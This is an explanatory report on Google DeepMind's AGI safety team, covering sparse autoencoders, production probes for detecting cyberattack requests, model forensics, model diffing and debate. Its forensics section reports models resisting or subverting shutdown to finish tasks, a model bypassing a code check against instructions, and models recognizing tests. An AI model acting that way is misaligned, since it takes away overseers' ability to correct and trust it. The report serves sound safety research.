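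Today the team would be less likely to take on its earlier research on grokking, the sudden generalization of networks. Shah still thought in 2025 that ASAT had the best explanation of grokking, but other researchers could study it on small models, often more quickly than inside Google. Shah says that everything is moderately hard at Google, including things that would be easy or impossible elsewhere. When important work falls outside the team's comparative advantage, Shah is now more likely to suggest collaborating with outsiders or mentoring through MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced ones.

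### The goals for 2025

In February 2025 Shah published six goals for the end of the year and guessed that the team would achieve four or five in spirit. The table compares them with the work that Shah and Farquhar described in July 2026. The comparison is generous to the team because it allows seven extra months and relies on the team's own summary.

| Goal for the end of 2025 | Public output by July 2026 | Achieved? |
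|---|---|---|
| Publish a roadmap for AGI safety that goes beyond the abilities in Google's Frontier Safety Framework | The April 2025 plan | Yes |
| Develop protections against misuse, and sketch a safety case that the team could finish quickly once a dangerous ability appears | Probes in production; a brief outline of misuse safety cases in the April 2025 plan | Partly. Outsiders cannot judge how quickly the team could finish a full case |
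| Develop more tests of skills such as stealth, build monitors for deceptive alignment, and sketch a safety case that relies on monitoring | Tests of stealth and situational awareness; monitors on AI agents inside Google | Tests and monitors, yes. The summary does not mention the sketch, so outsiders cannot judge it from there |
| Study in depth how far monitors can rely on a model's written reasoning, and how this might break | Several papers, including experiments and a measure for new model designs | Yes |
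| Show that some form of debate beats strong alternatives on a realistic, difficult task | Most of the experimental work is unpublished | Outsiders cannot judge |
| Have protections that use a model's internal activations ready to deploy, and outperforming those that use only its behavior, if only on speed or cost | Probes in production | Probably, though the date is unclear |

Counting partial successes, the team achieved about five of the six, in line with Shah's forecast. A strict reader would count two or three. Shah had also set a modest standard for the work on written reasoning, saying in advance that producing the evidence would be a success even if it did not help safety.

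### The move towards production

Shah and Farquhar describe the team in July 2026 as "fully in the midgame", with more attention to getting its methods into Google's products and internal systems, as in its work with the Gemini teams in Deep Alignment. They give three reasons for working on current models. First, models that can greatly speed up AI research will probably resemble today's, so the methods may carry over. Second, choices developers make now may be hard to undo later. Third, if progress is very fast, a Gemini model could soon be doing the research that matters.

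Farquhar and Shah expect control measures to become essential to safety in the near future. Much of the team's control research has depended on reading models' written reasoning, and they plan to do more work on how to respond if future models stop reasoning in readable text. They will also keep working on aligning very powerful systems, because they know of no other approach that might keep working as AI improves. This fits the plan's argument that a misaligned model, even under control, cannot be trusted to align its successors.

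They also name four ways in which they believe ASAT differs from the safety teams at Anthropic and OpenAI:

- It builds technical tools for governance. Rules need measurements that work across companies and are hard to cheat on. ASAT helped develop a way of measuring AI progress over several years, which the research group Epoch AI now uses for an index. This is a minority of the team's work, but Farquhar and Shah think that most other technical safety teams do none.
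- It prefers knowledge to advocacy. The team studied when it is risky to train a model on its written reasoning, for example, instead of building a demonstration in which such training goes wrong.
- It concentrates on much more capable future systems. One example is the honeypot evaluation, which gives a model a realistic opportunity for sabotage. Farquhar and Shah doubt that these tests matter much for today's models or for superintelligence, but think they may matter in between.
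- It has one overall approach, to which its various research bets contribute.

Farquhar and Shah present these as their impressions and do not claim that each difference is an advantage. Shah conceded in an online comment that the line between knowledge and advocacy "isn't clean". He said the distinction matters more for internal decisions, such as how much time to spend building influence inside the company. The move towards production will make that decision harder to avoid, because the team has to win over the people who run the products.

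Farquhar and Shah admit that the third difference, their focus on future systems, probably made them late to useful work on present ones. Their example is research inspired by the persona selection model, the idea that a language model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining and that post-training makes one of them dominant. They repeat in the same post that they expect much of the work on current systems not to carry over to the dangerous ones, but Deep Alignment is a bet that some of it will.

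### Hiring in 2026

Farquhar and Shah published the four differences mainly to attract people who like the team's approach. They look first for "mission alignment", the belief that AGI may come soon, that it could threaten humanity's existence and that the team has a responsibility to act. They also want people who take initiative, cope with uncertainty and put the team's needs first. Shared beliefs help a small team move quickly, but they may also mean that few recruits doubt the whole approach as its critics do. Farquhar and Shah do report significant disagreement within the team about the details and the best plan.

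Applicants send a CV and, ideally, a blunt note with one paragraph on why they would fit and another on why they want the job. Next is a short screening interview, without the programming puzzles that technology companies often set. Fairly few applicants then have about four remote interviews on a range of topics, and very few of those go on to meet particular groups within the team. The process usually takes at least a couple of months.

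Candidates may use AI coding agents without limit in every engineering interview. Farquhar and Shah expect most people who don't use them to fail, because the team cares about how productive someone is with these tools. Researchers still need to be fairly skilled engineers, and some roles depend more on engineering than on research experience. In 2025 Shah did not require a doctorate for any role, but applicants for research scientist posts needed comparable skill. Interviewers might ask whether an AI assistant would try to manipulate its own training if it learned how that training worked. They wanted to see how a candidate handled a confusing question with no correct answer.

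The team prefers San Francisco or London as a location but does not strictly require either. In its August 2026 advertisement for research engineers in the United States, Google offered a salary of $174,000 to $253,000, a target bonus of 15%, and shares. It asked for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and three years in software or machine learning.

Shah has long regarded people as the team's scarcest resource. In 2025 Shah estimated that a given percentage increase in staff, up to 25%, would do about ten times as much good as the same percentage increase in computing power. The team still tries to adapt to the strong people it finds, but Farquhar and Shah say its continuing duties leave less room for this than before.

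### Advising researchers outside Google

ASAT also influences research outside the team through mentoring. In early 2025 about ten members were doing substantial outside mentoring, and over the previous year they had supervised around 50 researchers, who produced about 25 papers. Shah and Farquhar count more than 70 pieces of outside work in the two years to July 2026. The two periods overlap, and a "piece of work" may not be a paper, so the figures are only weak evidence that the programme has grown.

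Supervising outside researchers is partly a way for the team to pursue ideas that don't benefit from being worked on inside a leading laboratory. Farquhar and Shah also see it as an investment in the field, and report that many former participants now work full-time on safety at GDM, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. Sometimes an outside project extends an internal one. ASAT investigated cases in which a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself and found that ambiguous instructions explained the behavior. It then supervised outside researchers who developed this kind of investigation further.

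## Why did the interpretability team turn away from sparse autoencoders?

The interpretability team, which studies the inside of Google's language models, spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can read. In March 2025 it moved most of its effort elsewhere because a much simpler tool had worked better than SAEs on a practical safety task, and other researchers were getting similar results on other tasks.

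Neel Nanda leads the team, as Shah and Farquhar confirmed in July 2026. Google does not seem to have published a founding date, but by April 2024 the group was using the name "Mech Interp" in its research notes, *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*. The name is short for mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behavior from its internal computations. In 2025 Google DeepMind advertised for a new subteam, Applied Interpretability, to make Google's products safer with methods that use a model's internals. Arthur Conmy would run it day to day, starting with a single recruit, who would formally report to Nanda. By July 2026 the whole group was called Language Model Interpretability, which better fits the wider range of work it had taken on.

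### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and updates that list layer by layer. The numbers rarely mean anything individually. The model seems to represent more concepts than the list has numbers by giving each concept a pattern across the whole list and letting the patterns overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network trained to separate those patterns without being given the concepts in advance.

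1. The encoder turns the activations, x, into a much longer list of feature activations, f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc). W_enc and b_enc are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero.
2. The decoder tries to rebuild the original list from the features, x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the pattern that belongs to one feature.
3. Training adjusts the learned numbers to reduce a loss, L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f). The first term is the reconstruction error. The sparsity penalty S(f) grows as more features become active, and λ sets how much that matters.

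Suppose x has only two numbers, (3.1, 3.9), and the SAE has three features with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same patterns as its weights and adds −4, −4 and 0. The first feature comes to 3.1 − 4 = −0.9 and the second to 3.9 − 4 = −0.1, so ReLU sets both to zero. The third comes to 0.6 × 3.1 + 0.8 × 3.9 = 4.98. Multiplying its pattern by 4.98 gives (2.99, 3.98), which is close to x, with a squared error of about 0.02. If S is the number of active features and λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12. The first two features together could rebuild x exactly, but using both would give a loss of 0.2, so training favors the third feature alone. After training, researchers look at the text that activates a feature most strongly and try to name the concept it represents.

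Early SAEs penalized the sum of the activations instead of the number of active features, which makes training easier but shrinks every activation. In the example, the lowest loss would then come from an activation of 4.93 instead of the accurate 4.98. In 2024 the team published two designs that deal with this shrinkage. A Gated SAE has one part that selects the active features and another that computes their strength, and the penalty applies only to the selecting part. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, sets anything below it to zero, leaves anything above it unchanged, and penalizes the number of active features directly.

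Shah and colleagues reported that both designs substantially improved the trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction. In blinded studies, the resulting features were no harder to interpret. The team then released Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for every layer and sublayer of two small open Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. This let outsiders do the research without paying to train SAEs themselves. Interpretability was then one of ASAT's three "big bets", alongside amplified oversight and frontier safety.

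The count penalty also had a flaw, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained in March 2025. It controls only how often features are active on average, so two features that are each active on 10% of tokens receive the same total penalty as one active on 19% and another on 1%. The very frequent features were often impossible to interpret. The team added a term that grows with the square of the frequency, making the penalty p(1 + p/p₀) for a feature active on a share p of tokens. With p₀ at 10%, the total penalty is 0.40 for the first pair and 0.56 for the second. The change removed most of the very frequent features and made reconstruction only slightly worse. It was another improvement to SAEs, but it did not show that anyone could do something useful with them.

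### The 2025 test

To find out, the team looked for a task that other people cared about and that it could describe without mentioning interpretability. It chose detecting harmful requests, including those disguised by a jailbreak. The competing method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high. Probes are trained on labelled examples, so a probe was likely to win on familiar kinds of prompt. The team expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar ones, because a classifier built from a few readable features should be less able to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

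Smith and colleagues ran the test on Gemma 2 9B. They trained on 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and ordinary ones from Alpaca. They added jailbreaks to some of the harmful prompts and made some harmless prompts look harmful, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Its jailbreaks and its ways of making harmless prompts look harmful had not appeared in training.

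The team scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The linear probe scored 1.0 on its training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using one SAE feature could not fit the training data. One using about 20 features fit it and also handled new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar collections. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of this gap.

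In another experiment, the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Its performance was 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the original activations for familiar prompts, and 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent.

SAEs did help the team clean its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed such clues before the comparison, which was slightly unfair to SAEs because the linear probe also benefited from the cleaning. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-authored, found such clues with simpler methods as well. The paper also tested SAE classifiers on scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data. They did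 best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative.

Smith and colleagues did not think their own result alone justified a change of direction. They also weighed other groups' poor results in using SAEs to steer models or make them forget things. Some results were more favorable. Anthropic, for example, found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse. But the team argued that a great advance should not be this hard to demonstrate. It speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but kept them as a tool for investigating strange behavior.

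The test did not show why SAEs performed worse. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would perform poorly, or these SAEs may have learned the right concepts badly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) supports the second explanation. On artificial data whose true features the researchers knew, three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Reconstruction was one of the two things the team had spent 2024 improving, but these results suggest that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of the true features.

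### The pragmatic programme

In December 2025, the team drew a general lesson in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Instead of hoping to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, as it once had, it now wanted to make progress on specific problems that matter for AGI safety and to check that progress with experiments.

Under this approach, a project begins with a "North Star" goal, such as preventing future models from behaving differently when they are being tested. Researchers cannot study future models, so they choose a proxy task, a measurable version of the problem in a current model. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and develop something new only if those fail. Researchers can still pursue a project out of curiosity, but the team aims to decide within about two weeks whether an idea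 is working.

The team's main example, which appears in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's alignment tests found no misbehavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become good at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested, then subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate of misbehavior rose from 0% to about 8%. SAEs did not beat this simple method, although many people had hoped they would find cleaner directions. The GDM team acknowledged that the direction might also contain concepts related to misbehavior, so that subtracting it caused some of the increase, but thought this unlikely in Anthropic's case.

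A proxy task can also test understanding. In another Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues to find out what it was. The GDM team remains enthusiastic about SAE research of this kind. SAEs have revealed things nobody was looking for, such as features that show whether a model knows facts about a particular person or place. When researchers already know what they want to find, the team thinks building a dataset for it works better than using an SAE.

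### The case for understanding models in full

Some researchers think the team gave up too much. In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter argued that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs by working backwards from their usefulness. The commenter said that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change, and would have done worse if they had considered only projects likely to be useful within ten years. The commenter also worried that the next generation of safety researchers would abandon the goal of understanding intelligence before they knew what they were abandoning. Another participant replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps, which can substantially reduce the risk.

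*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) makes a different objection. Interpretability takes a lot of resources, and pragmatists compare it with methods that need fewer because they ignore a model's internals. The research that wins this comparison survives, even if it explains nothing. This is a real risk for a team that chooses its projects by proxy tasks. For example, a probe can detect a harmful request without showing how the model represents harm.

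The team concedes that it has, in the strict sense, given up on complete reverse-engineering, and its members disagree about how much undirected research to do. It argues that most interpretability researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work, so the next person to join the field will probably do more good as a pragmatist. It also gives substantial weight to AGI arriving within two to five years. Someone confident that AGI is decades away has much less reason to accept the two-week limits, though the team would still want ambitious research to be validated on tasks. In a separate 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin summarized Nanda as believing that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

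### Probes for Gemini

The linear probe that had beaten SAEs used little enough computation to run in a product. Conmy had already worked with Gemini Safety to build protections based on Gemini's internals, and this required solving awkward problems in the highly optimized code that runs the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the next stage, when the team built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Engels had also co-led the critical study of SAE classifiers.

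Cyberattacks are hard to detect because harmful requests resemble the everyday questions of programmers and security staff. Long prompts made detection harder. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code, with a harmful request at the start, at the end or before the last block of code. A standard linear probe scores each token and averages the scores, so ten tokens that reveal an attack get only about one ninety-thousandth of the weight. The probe missed 99% of these attacks.

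Taking the highest score instead of the average causes the opposite problem, because a long harmless prompt gives the probe hundreds of thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. One probe of this type flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The probe that the team selected for its further experiments compromises. It computes a weighted average over every run of ten neighboring tokens and takes the highest of them:

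score = max over t of ( Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ ), with j running from t − 9 to t

Here vⱼ is the harm score of token j, and αⱼ is that token's learned weight. The table compares this probe with others and with Gemini models that read the whole prompt and classify it.

| Classifier | Overall error | Missed attacks in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Missed attacks disguised as stories |
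|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 6.18% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 47.56% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 2.53% | 4.76% | 1.72% | 27.61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 55.41% | 0.2% | 41.76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 13.42% | 0.2% | 33.87% |

AlphaEvolve is a Google system that uses language models to write and improve programs. The probe it produced did about as well as the best human-designed ones.

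In places Kramár and colleagues write that their best probes beat the language models, but these figures put the probes slightly behind Flash and Pro and ahead of only Flash Lite. Cost is the stronger argument for probes, which are more than 10,000 times cheaper to run. The team also tried a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini. A cascade with Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error are wide and overlap.

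The overall error figure makes every classifier in the table look better than it is at catching attacks. It weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, since attacks are rare and Google does not want to block programmers. The selected probe has an overall error of 2.64%, but it missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Training the probes on long prompts also worked, with an overall error of 2.38%, but raised the cost of training 22-fold. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

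### Model forensics

The team's other main line of work is model forensics, which means investigating why a model did something alarming. If a company's coding agent disables the software that monitors it, the company needs to know whether the agent did so by mistake or on purpose, because an agent acting on purpose will look for a way around a simple fix. The best-known investigation of this kind used no special tools.

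The team's first case began when Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, reported that some models sabotage their own shutdown. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team rebuilt the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model worked through math problems by running a command that fetched the next one. On the third request, it received a warning that the next request would shut it down before it could submit its answers. The team counted any response other than immediately running the command as a failure to comply, including harmless ones such as trying to submit early.

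| Version of the experiment | Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown in the instructions | 7% |
| Instructions said to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions said that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and the model would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown came after the model had submitted its answers | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied in all of their 500 runs with the clarified instructions. The team found the explanation by reading Gemini's written reasoning, in which the model tried to finish the user's task. The team concluded that the conflict came from ambiguous instructions and that the experiment was weak evidence for a survival drive. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and the team accepted that resistance might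 return in a modified setting.

One reader objected that the model had still reasoned in a worrying way, because it worked out that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal and acted on that. Explicit instructions can override such reasoning in one case, but nobody can write an instruction for every harmful shortcut. A defender of the study distinguished avoiding shutdown to complete a particular task from a general tendency to stay running, and argued that the first explains everything in this experiment. Even if that is right, a model will sometimes work around its overseers when its instructions leave room to.

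*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and also finds that wording matters a great deal. Several models still sometimes subverted the shutdown to finish their task. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, even though developers normally put their most important rules there.

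The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* lists ten alarming behaviors for which researchers later found innocent explanations. The list is meant to show that this happens, so it doesn't measure how often. The essay also reports a case where the bad behavior was at least partly real. Researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, to make a small code change, but an automatic check blocked the change until the model fixed many old errors. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions.

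The researchers reduced the number of errors, and the model cheated less often, as one would expect if it was avoiding work. They then let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It never chose a narrow review more often after cheating than after honest work, so they found no sign that it was hiding anything. But the model might have recognized that it was being tested or misunderstood the choice. *Model Incrimination*, the paper on this and other cases, used six such environments and found that reading a model's reasoning for ideas and then changing the environment to test them is highly effective.

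That method depends on reasoning that people can read. Shah and Farquhar say a key goal of the interpretability team is to prepare for models that don't produce such reasoning.

### Comparing two models

Unlike forensics, which starts from a known incident, model diffing compares two versions of a model to find changes that nobody has noticed. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) describes an agent, itself a language model, that writes prompts, sends them to both versions and looks for consistent differences. It has up to ten rounds, with up to five responses per prompt from each model. The team tells it to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and runs it 50 times on each pair.

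Some of the differences it found were relevant to safety. When Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to help with violence or weapons, it often added a suicide helpline number, whereas Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user mentioned self-harm. Others were odd. When asked for a short story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always made the hero a man and often called him Elias Thorne, unlike Gemini 2.5 Flash.

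The team also created differences between models to test the agent. The agent rarely reported a difference when it compared a model with itself. When the team gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction, such as never using the letter "e" if the prompt contained quotation marks, the agent was better at finding the strange behavior than at finding what triggered it. With subtler changes, such as making answers about 10% longer, it almost always did better than an agent that could see only one of the models.

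The agent failed on a model that outside researchers had trained to assume that its user was a woman. It reported real differences, such as shorter answers with less formatting, but missed the assumption about the user's gender. The team blamed the test model because its training had changed so much else. That is fair, but real training also changes many things at once, and a hidden flaw in a new Gemini might be just as easy to miss. Shah and Farquhar report that the agents have already helped several Deep Alignment projects.

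These agents never examine a model's internals. Other researchers have built diffing methods on SAEs, and *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested one against a plain language model that reads the answers of the two models being compared to 1,000 real user prompts. The plain method was competitive with the SAE method.

The team has continued to supply SAEs to others. In December 2025, three weeks after publishing its pragmatic programme, it released Gemma Scope 2 for the newer Gemma 3 models. The release also contains skip-transcoders, which are related to SAEs but predict the output of part of the network from its input. Researchers can use them to trace how one feature leads to another.

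## How could people supervise an AI that outperforms them?

ASAT calls its research on this question amplified oversight. It continues the work of Scalable Alignment, the team Geoffrey Irving led at DeepMind. Shah and Farquhar name no leader for the area in their July 2026 summary. Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel and Jonah Brown-Cohen have been lead authors of ASAT's papers on debate. Rishub Jain and Sophie Bridgers led its main study of human raters, the people who score a model's answers.

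Developers train models by rewarding the answers a supervisor approves of, so if the supervisor overlooks an error, training rewards the error too. The harder the task, the more errors a supervisor is likely to overlook. ASAT therefore aims for supervision as good as that of someone who understood all of the AI's reasons. Shah and colleagues avoid the more common term, scalable oversight, because it can also mean supervising a very large number of answers.

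### Debate

Developers train the two AIs in a debate by rewarding the one that the judge believes, so both learn to argue in whatever way convinces the judge. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than the truth, because an opponent can point out the flaw in a lie.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. An opposing AI objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes one step, which relies on a library of ready-made code. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company runs a different version. A person can settle the argument by checking the version, without reading the rest of the program.

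Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and analysed it with complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. They proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge working in polynomial time can decide any problem in a class called PSPACE. Polynomial time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the time needed roughly doubles with each symbol added to the problem.

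Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a computation with a billion steps. One states what the computer's memory contains at the halfway point. The opponent says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat the process with that half. After 30 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

The judge relies entirely on the opponent to choose the right half each time. To be sure of its choice, the opponent may have to repeat the whole computation, which could take too long for any real computer. Shah and colleagues point out that a perfect AI's ability to refute a lie doesn't help if the AIs that developers train can't refute it.

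### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. They changed the rules to fix several problems, but *Debate Update* describes one they could not fix. A dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

For example, let x be the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor of x. Both debaters know that this is false, but the opponent can't tell which range to challenge. If each round offers ten choices and only one leads to the flaw, an opponent who guesses has a one in ten billion chance of finding the flaw after ten rounds.

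Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided the problem by dropping repeated splitting. In their simplest version, one debater writes out the complete argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The opponent points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

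People often disagree about a step, so another version uses probabilities. Suppose an AI reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in its methods. If the opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the reviewing AI wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. This saves human effort only if small errors in the individual judgements have little effect on the conclusion.

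The new rules still require a full argument that people could judge, and that argument may be impossibly long. Brown-Cohen explained why in a 2024 post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*. An AI might reach a conclusion in 1,000 steps that only another AI could judge. If the length of an argument people could judge grows as the fourth power of that number, it would have a trillion steps. The debaters would then have to explore only a small part of it, which means splitting the problem up again and risking obfuscated arguments.

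### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed rules that let an AI split its claim into subclaims but no longer require the honest side to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, makes the claim and splits it. The other, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then has to show where those probabilities are wrong.

For example, a program might have ten parts, one of which is broken. The prover claims that the program works. Neither AI can tell which part is broken, but the estimator has good evidence that one is.

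1. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0%. The prover earns an opening reward to the extent that the estimator agrees with its answer, so here it earns nothing.
2. The prover splits its claim into ten subclaims, each stating that one part works.
3. The estimator forecasts that exactly one part is broken and that it could equally be any of them, which gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. This fits the 0% for the whole program. If it didn't, the prover could earn a reward by correctly predicting the direction of the mismatch.
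4. The prover picks one subclaim and bets that 90% is too high or too low.
5. In a longer debate the prover would now split that subclaim further. Here a person checks the part, and the prover wins or loses the difference between the estimate and the truth.

If the prover bets that 90% is too low, it wins 0.1 when the part works and loses 0.9 when it is broken. Since it can only guess, its expected gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Betting the other way also gives 0, so the prover can't profit from a flaw it has hidden this well.

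Honest provers have a harder time under these rules. Suppose all ten parts work and the prover knows this, but the estimator gives the program only a 20% chance of working. The estimator can divide the 80% chance of failure evenly among the parts, giving each a 92% chance of working. The prover can pick any part and bet that 92% is too low, but it wins only 0.08, even though the estimate for the whole program was 80 percentage points too low.

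The rules therefore favor stable arguments, in which small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the main claim. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the main claim has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. For the ten-part program, ρ is 10 because one broken part is enough to break the whole program.

Arguments that rest on many pieces of evidence do better. If eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, overturning two of the eight would remove the majority. To cast doubt on the majority, an estimator would have to give each of the eight a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. It is still 4 if 800 of 1,200 studies support the drug.

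Stability also determines how many debates training requires. The available reward grows by a factor of ρ in each round, so that an honest prover's eventual win makes up for its earlier losses. Developers need on the order of ρ^d debates of d rounds to get a useful training signal. With five rounds and a ρ of 4, that is about 1,000 debates. Guessing which of ten subclaims is flawed in every round would take about 100,000.

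The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- An honest prover must have a stable argument available. If it has none, it loses even when it is right, so the method errs towards rejecting true claims. Dishonest provers gain nothing from unstable arguments.
- The honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim that might come up, on nearly all the questions.
- Each claim must split into only a few subclaims. The proof's limit on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is more than a billion when q is 10.
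- The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still get individual debates wrong.

The first and third assumptions are in tension. Stability saves the most when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims, but the proof allows only a few subclaims. Real models may be able to handle far more subclaims than the proof allows, though only experiments could show that. The proof also shows only that a good estimator of limited size exists. Its procedure for constructing the estimator requires the true answers, so nobody can run it, and developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar.

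An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three of its authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the new definition. The paper suggests that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and save debate for uncertain evidence. That would suit the method, since mathematical proofs are unstable: one false step ruins them. The paper also lists unsolved problems, including systematic errors by human judges and debaters that hide information in their subclaims.

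### The 2024 experiments

ASAT had already tried debate with real models. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker language models in place of human judges. It covered nine tasks, each with 128 questions that had two possible answers. In three reading tasks, only the debaters could see the article that contained the answer. Five others tested mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and one combined text with images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models. They argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn.

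The researchers compared debate with two alternatives. In direct answering, the judge chose an answer by itself. In consultancy, a single AI argued for an answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask it questions.

Debate produced more accurate judgements than consultancy, but that is a low bar, since a consultant arguing for the wrong answer faces no opponent. Direct answering was a harder test, particularly on the five text tasks without a hidden article:

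| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. Kenton and Siegel's team thought the two middle rows were the most informative. Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates, and a judge as capable as the debaters has little to learn from them.

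Shah and colleagues listed three findings that disappointed them:

- Debate did significantly worse on the reading tasks than giving the judge the article. Theory suggests that it should do nearly as well or better.
- When the debaters had no hidden information, weak judges did not do better with debate than without it.
- Stronger debaters improved the judges' accuracy only a little, and debate can succeed in the long run only if they improve it a lot.

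The judges seemed to be the main weakness. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 about formal logic, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had identified the flaw. The other 12 came from a set of trick questions, and half of those questions were ambiguous. More rounds of debate did not significantly help, and asking the judges to reason in writing before deciding tended to make them worse.

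Debate did better in a variant closer to how developers might use it, in which an AI chose which answer to defend. The AI chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges listening to a single consultant believed it about as readily whether it had chosen correctly or wrongly. In debate, judges were much better at noticing wrong choices, though somewhat worse at accepting correct ones. Training with consultancy would therefore reward many of the AI's existing mistakes.

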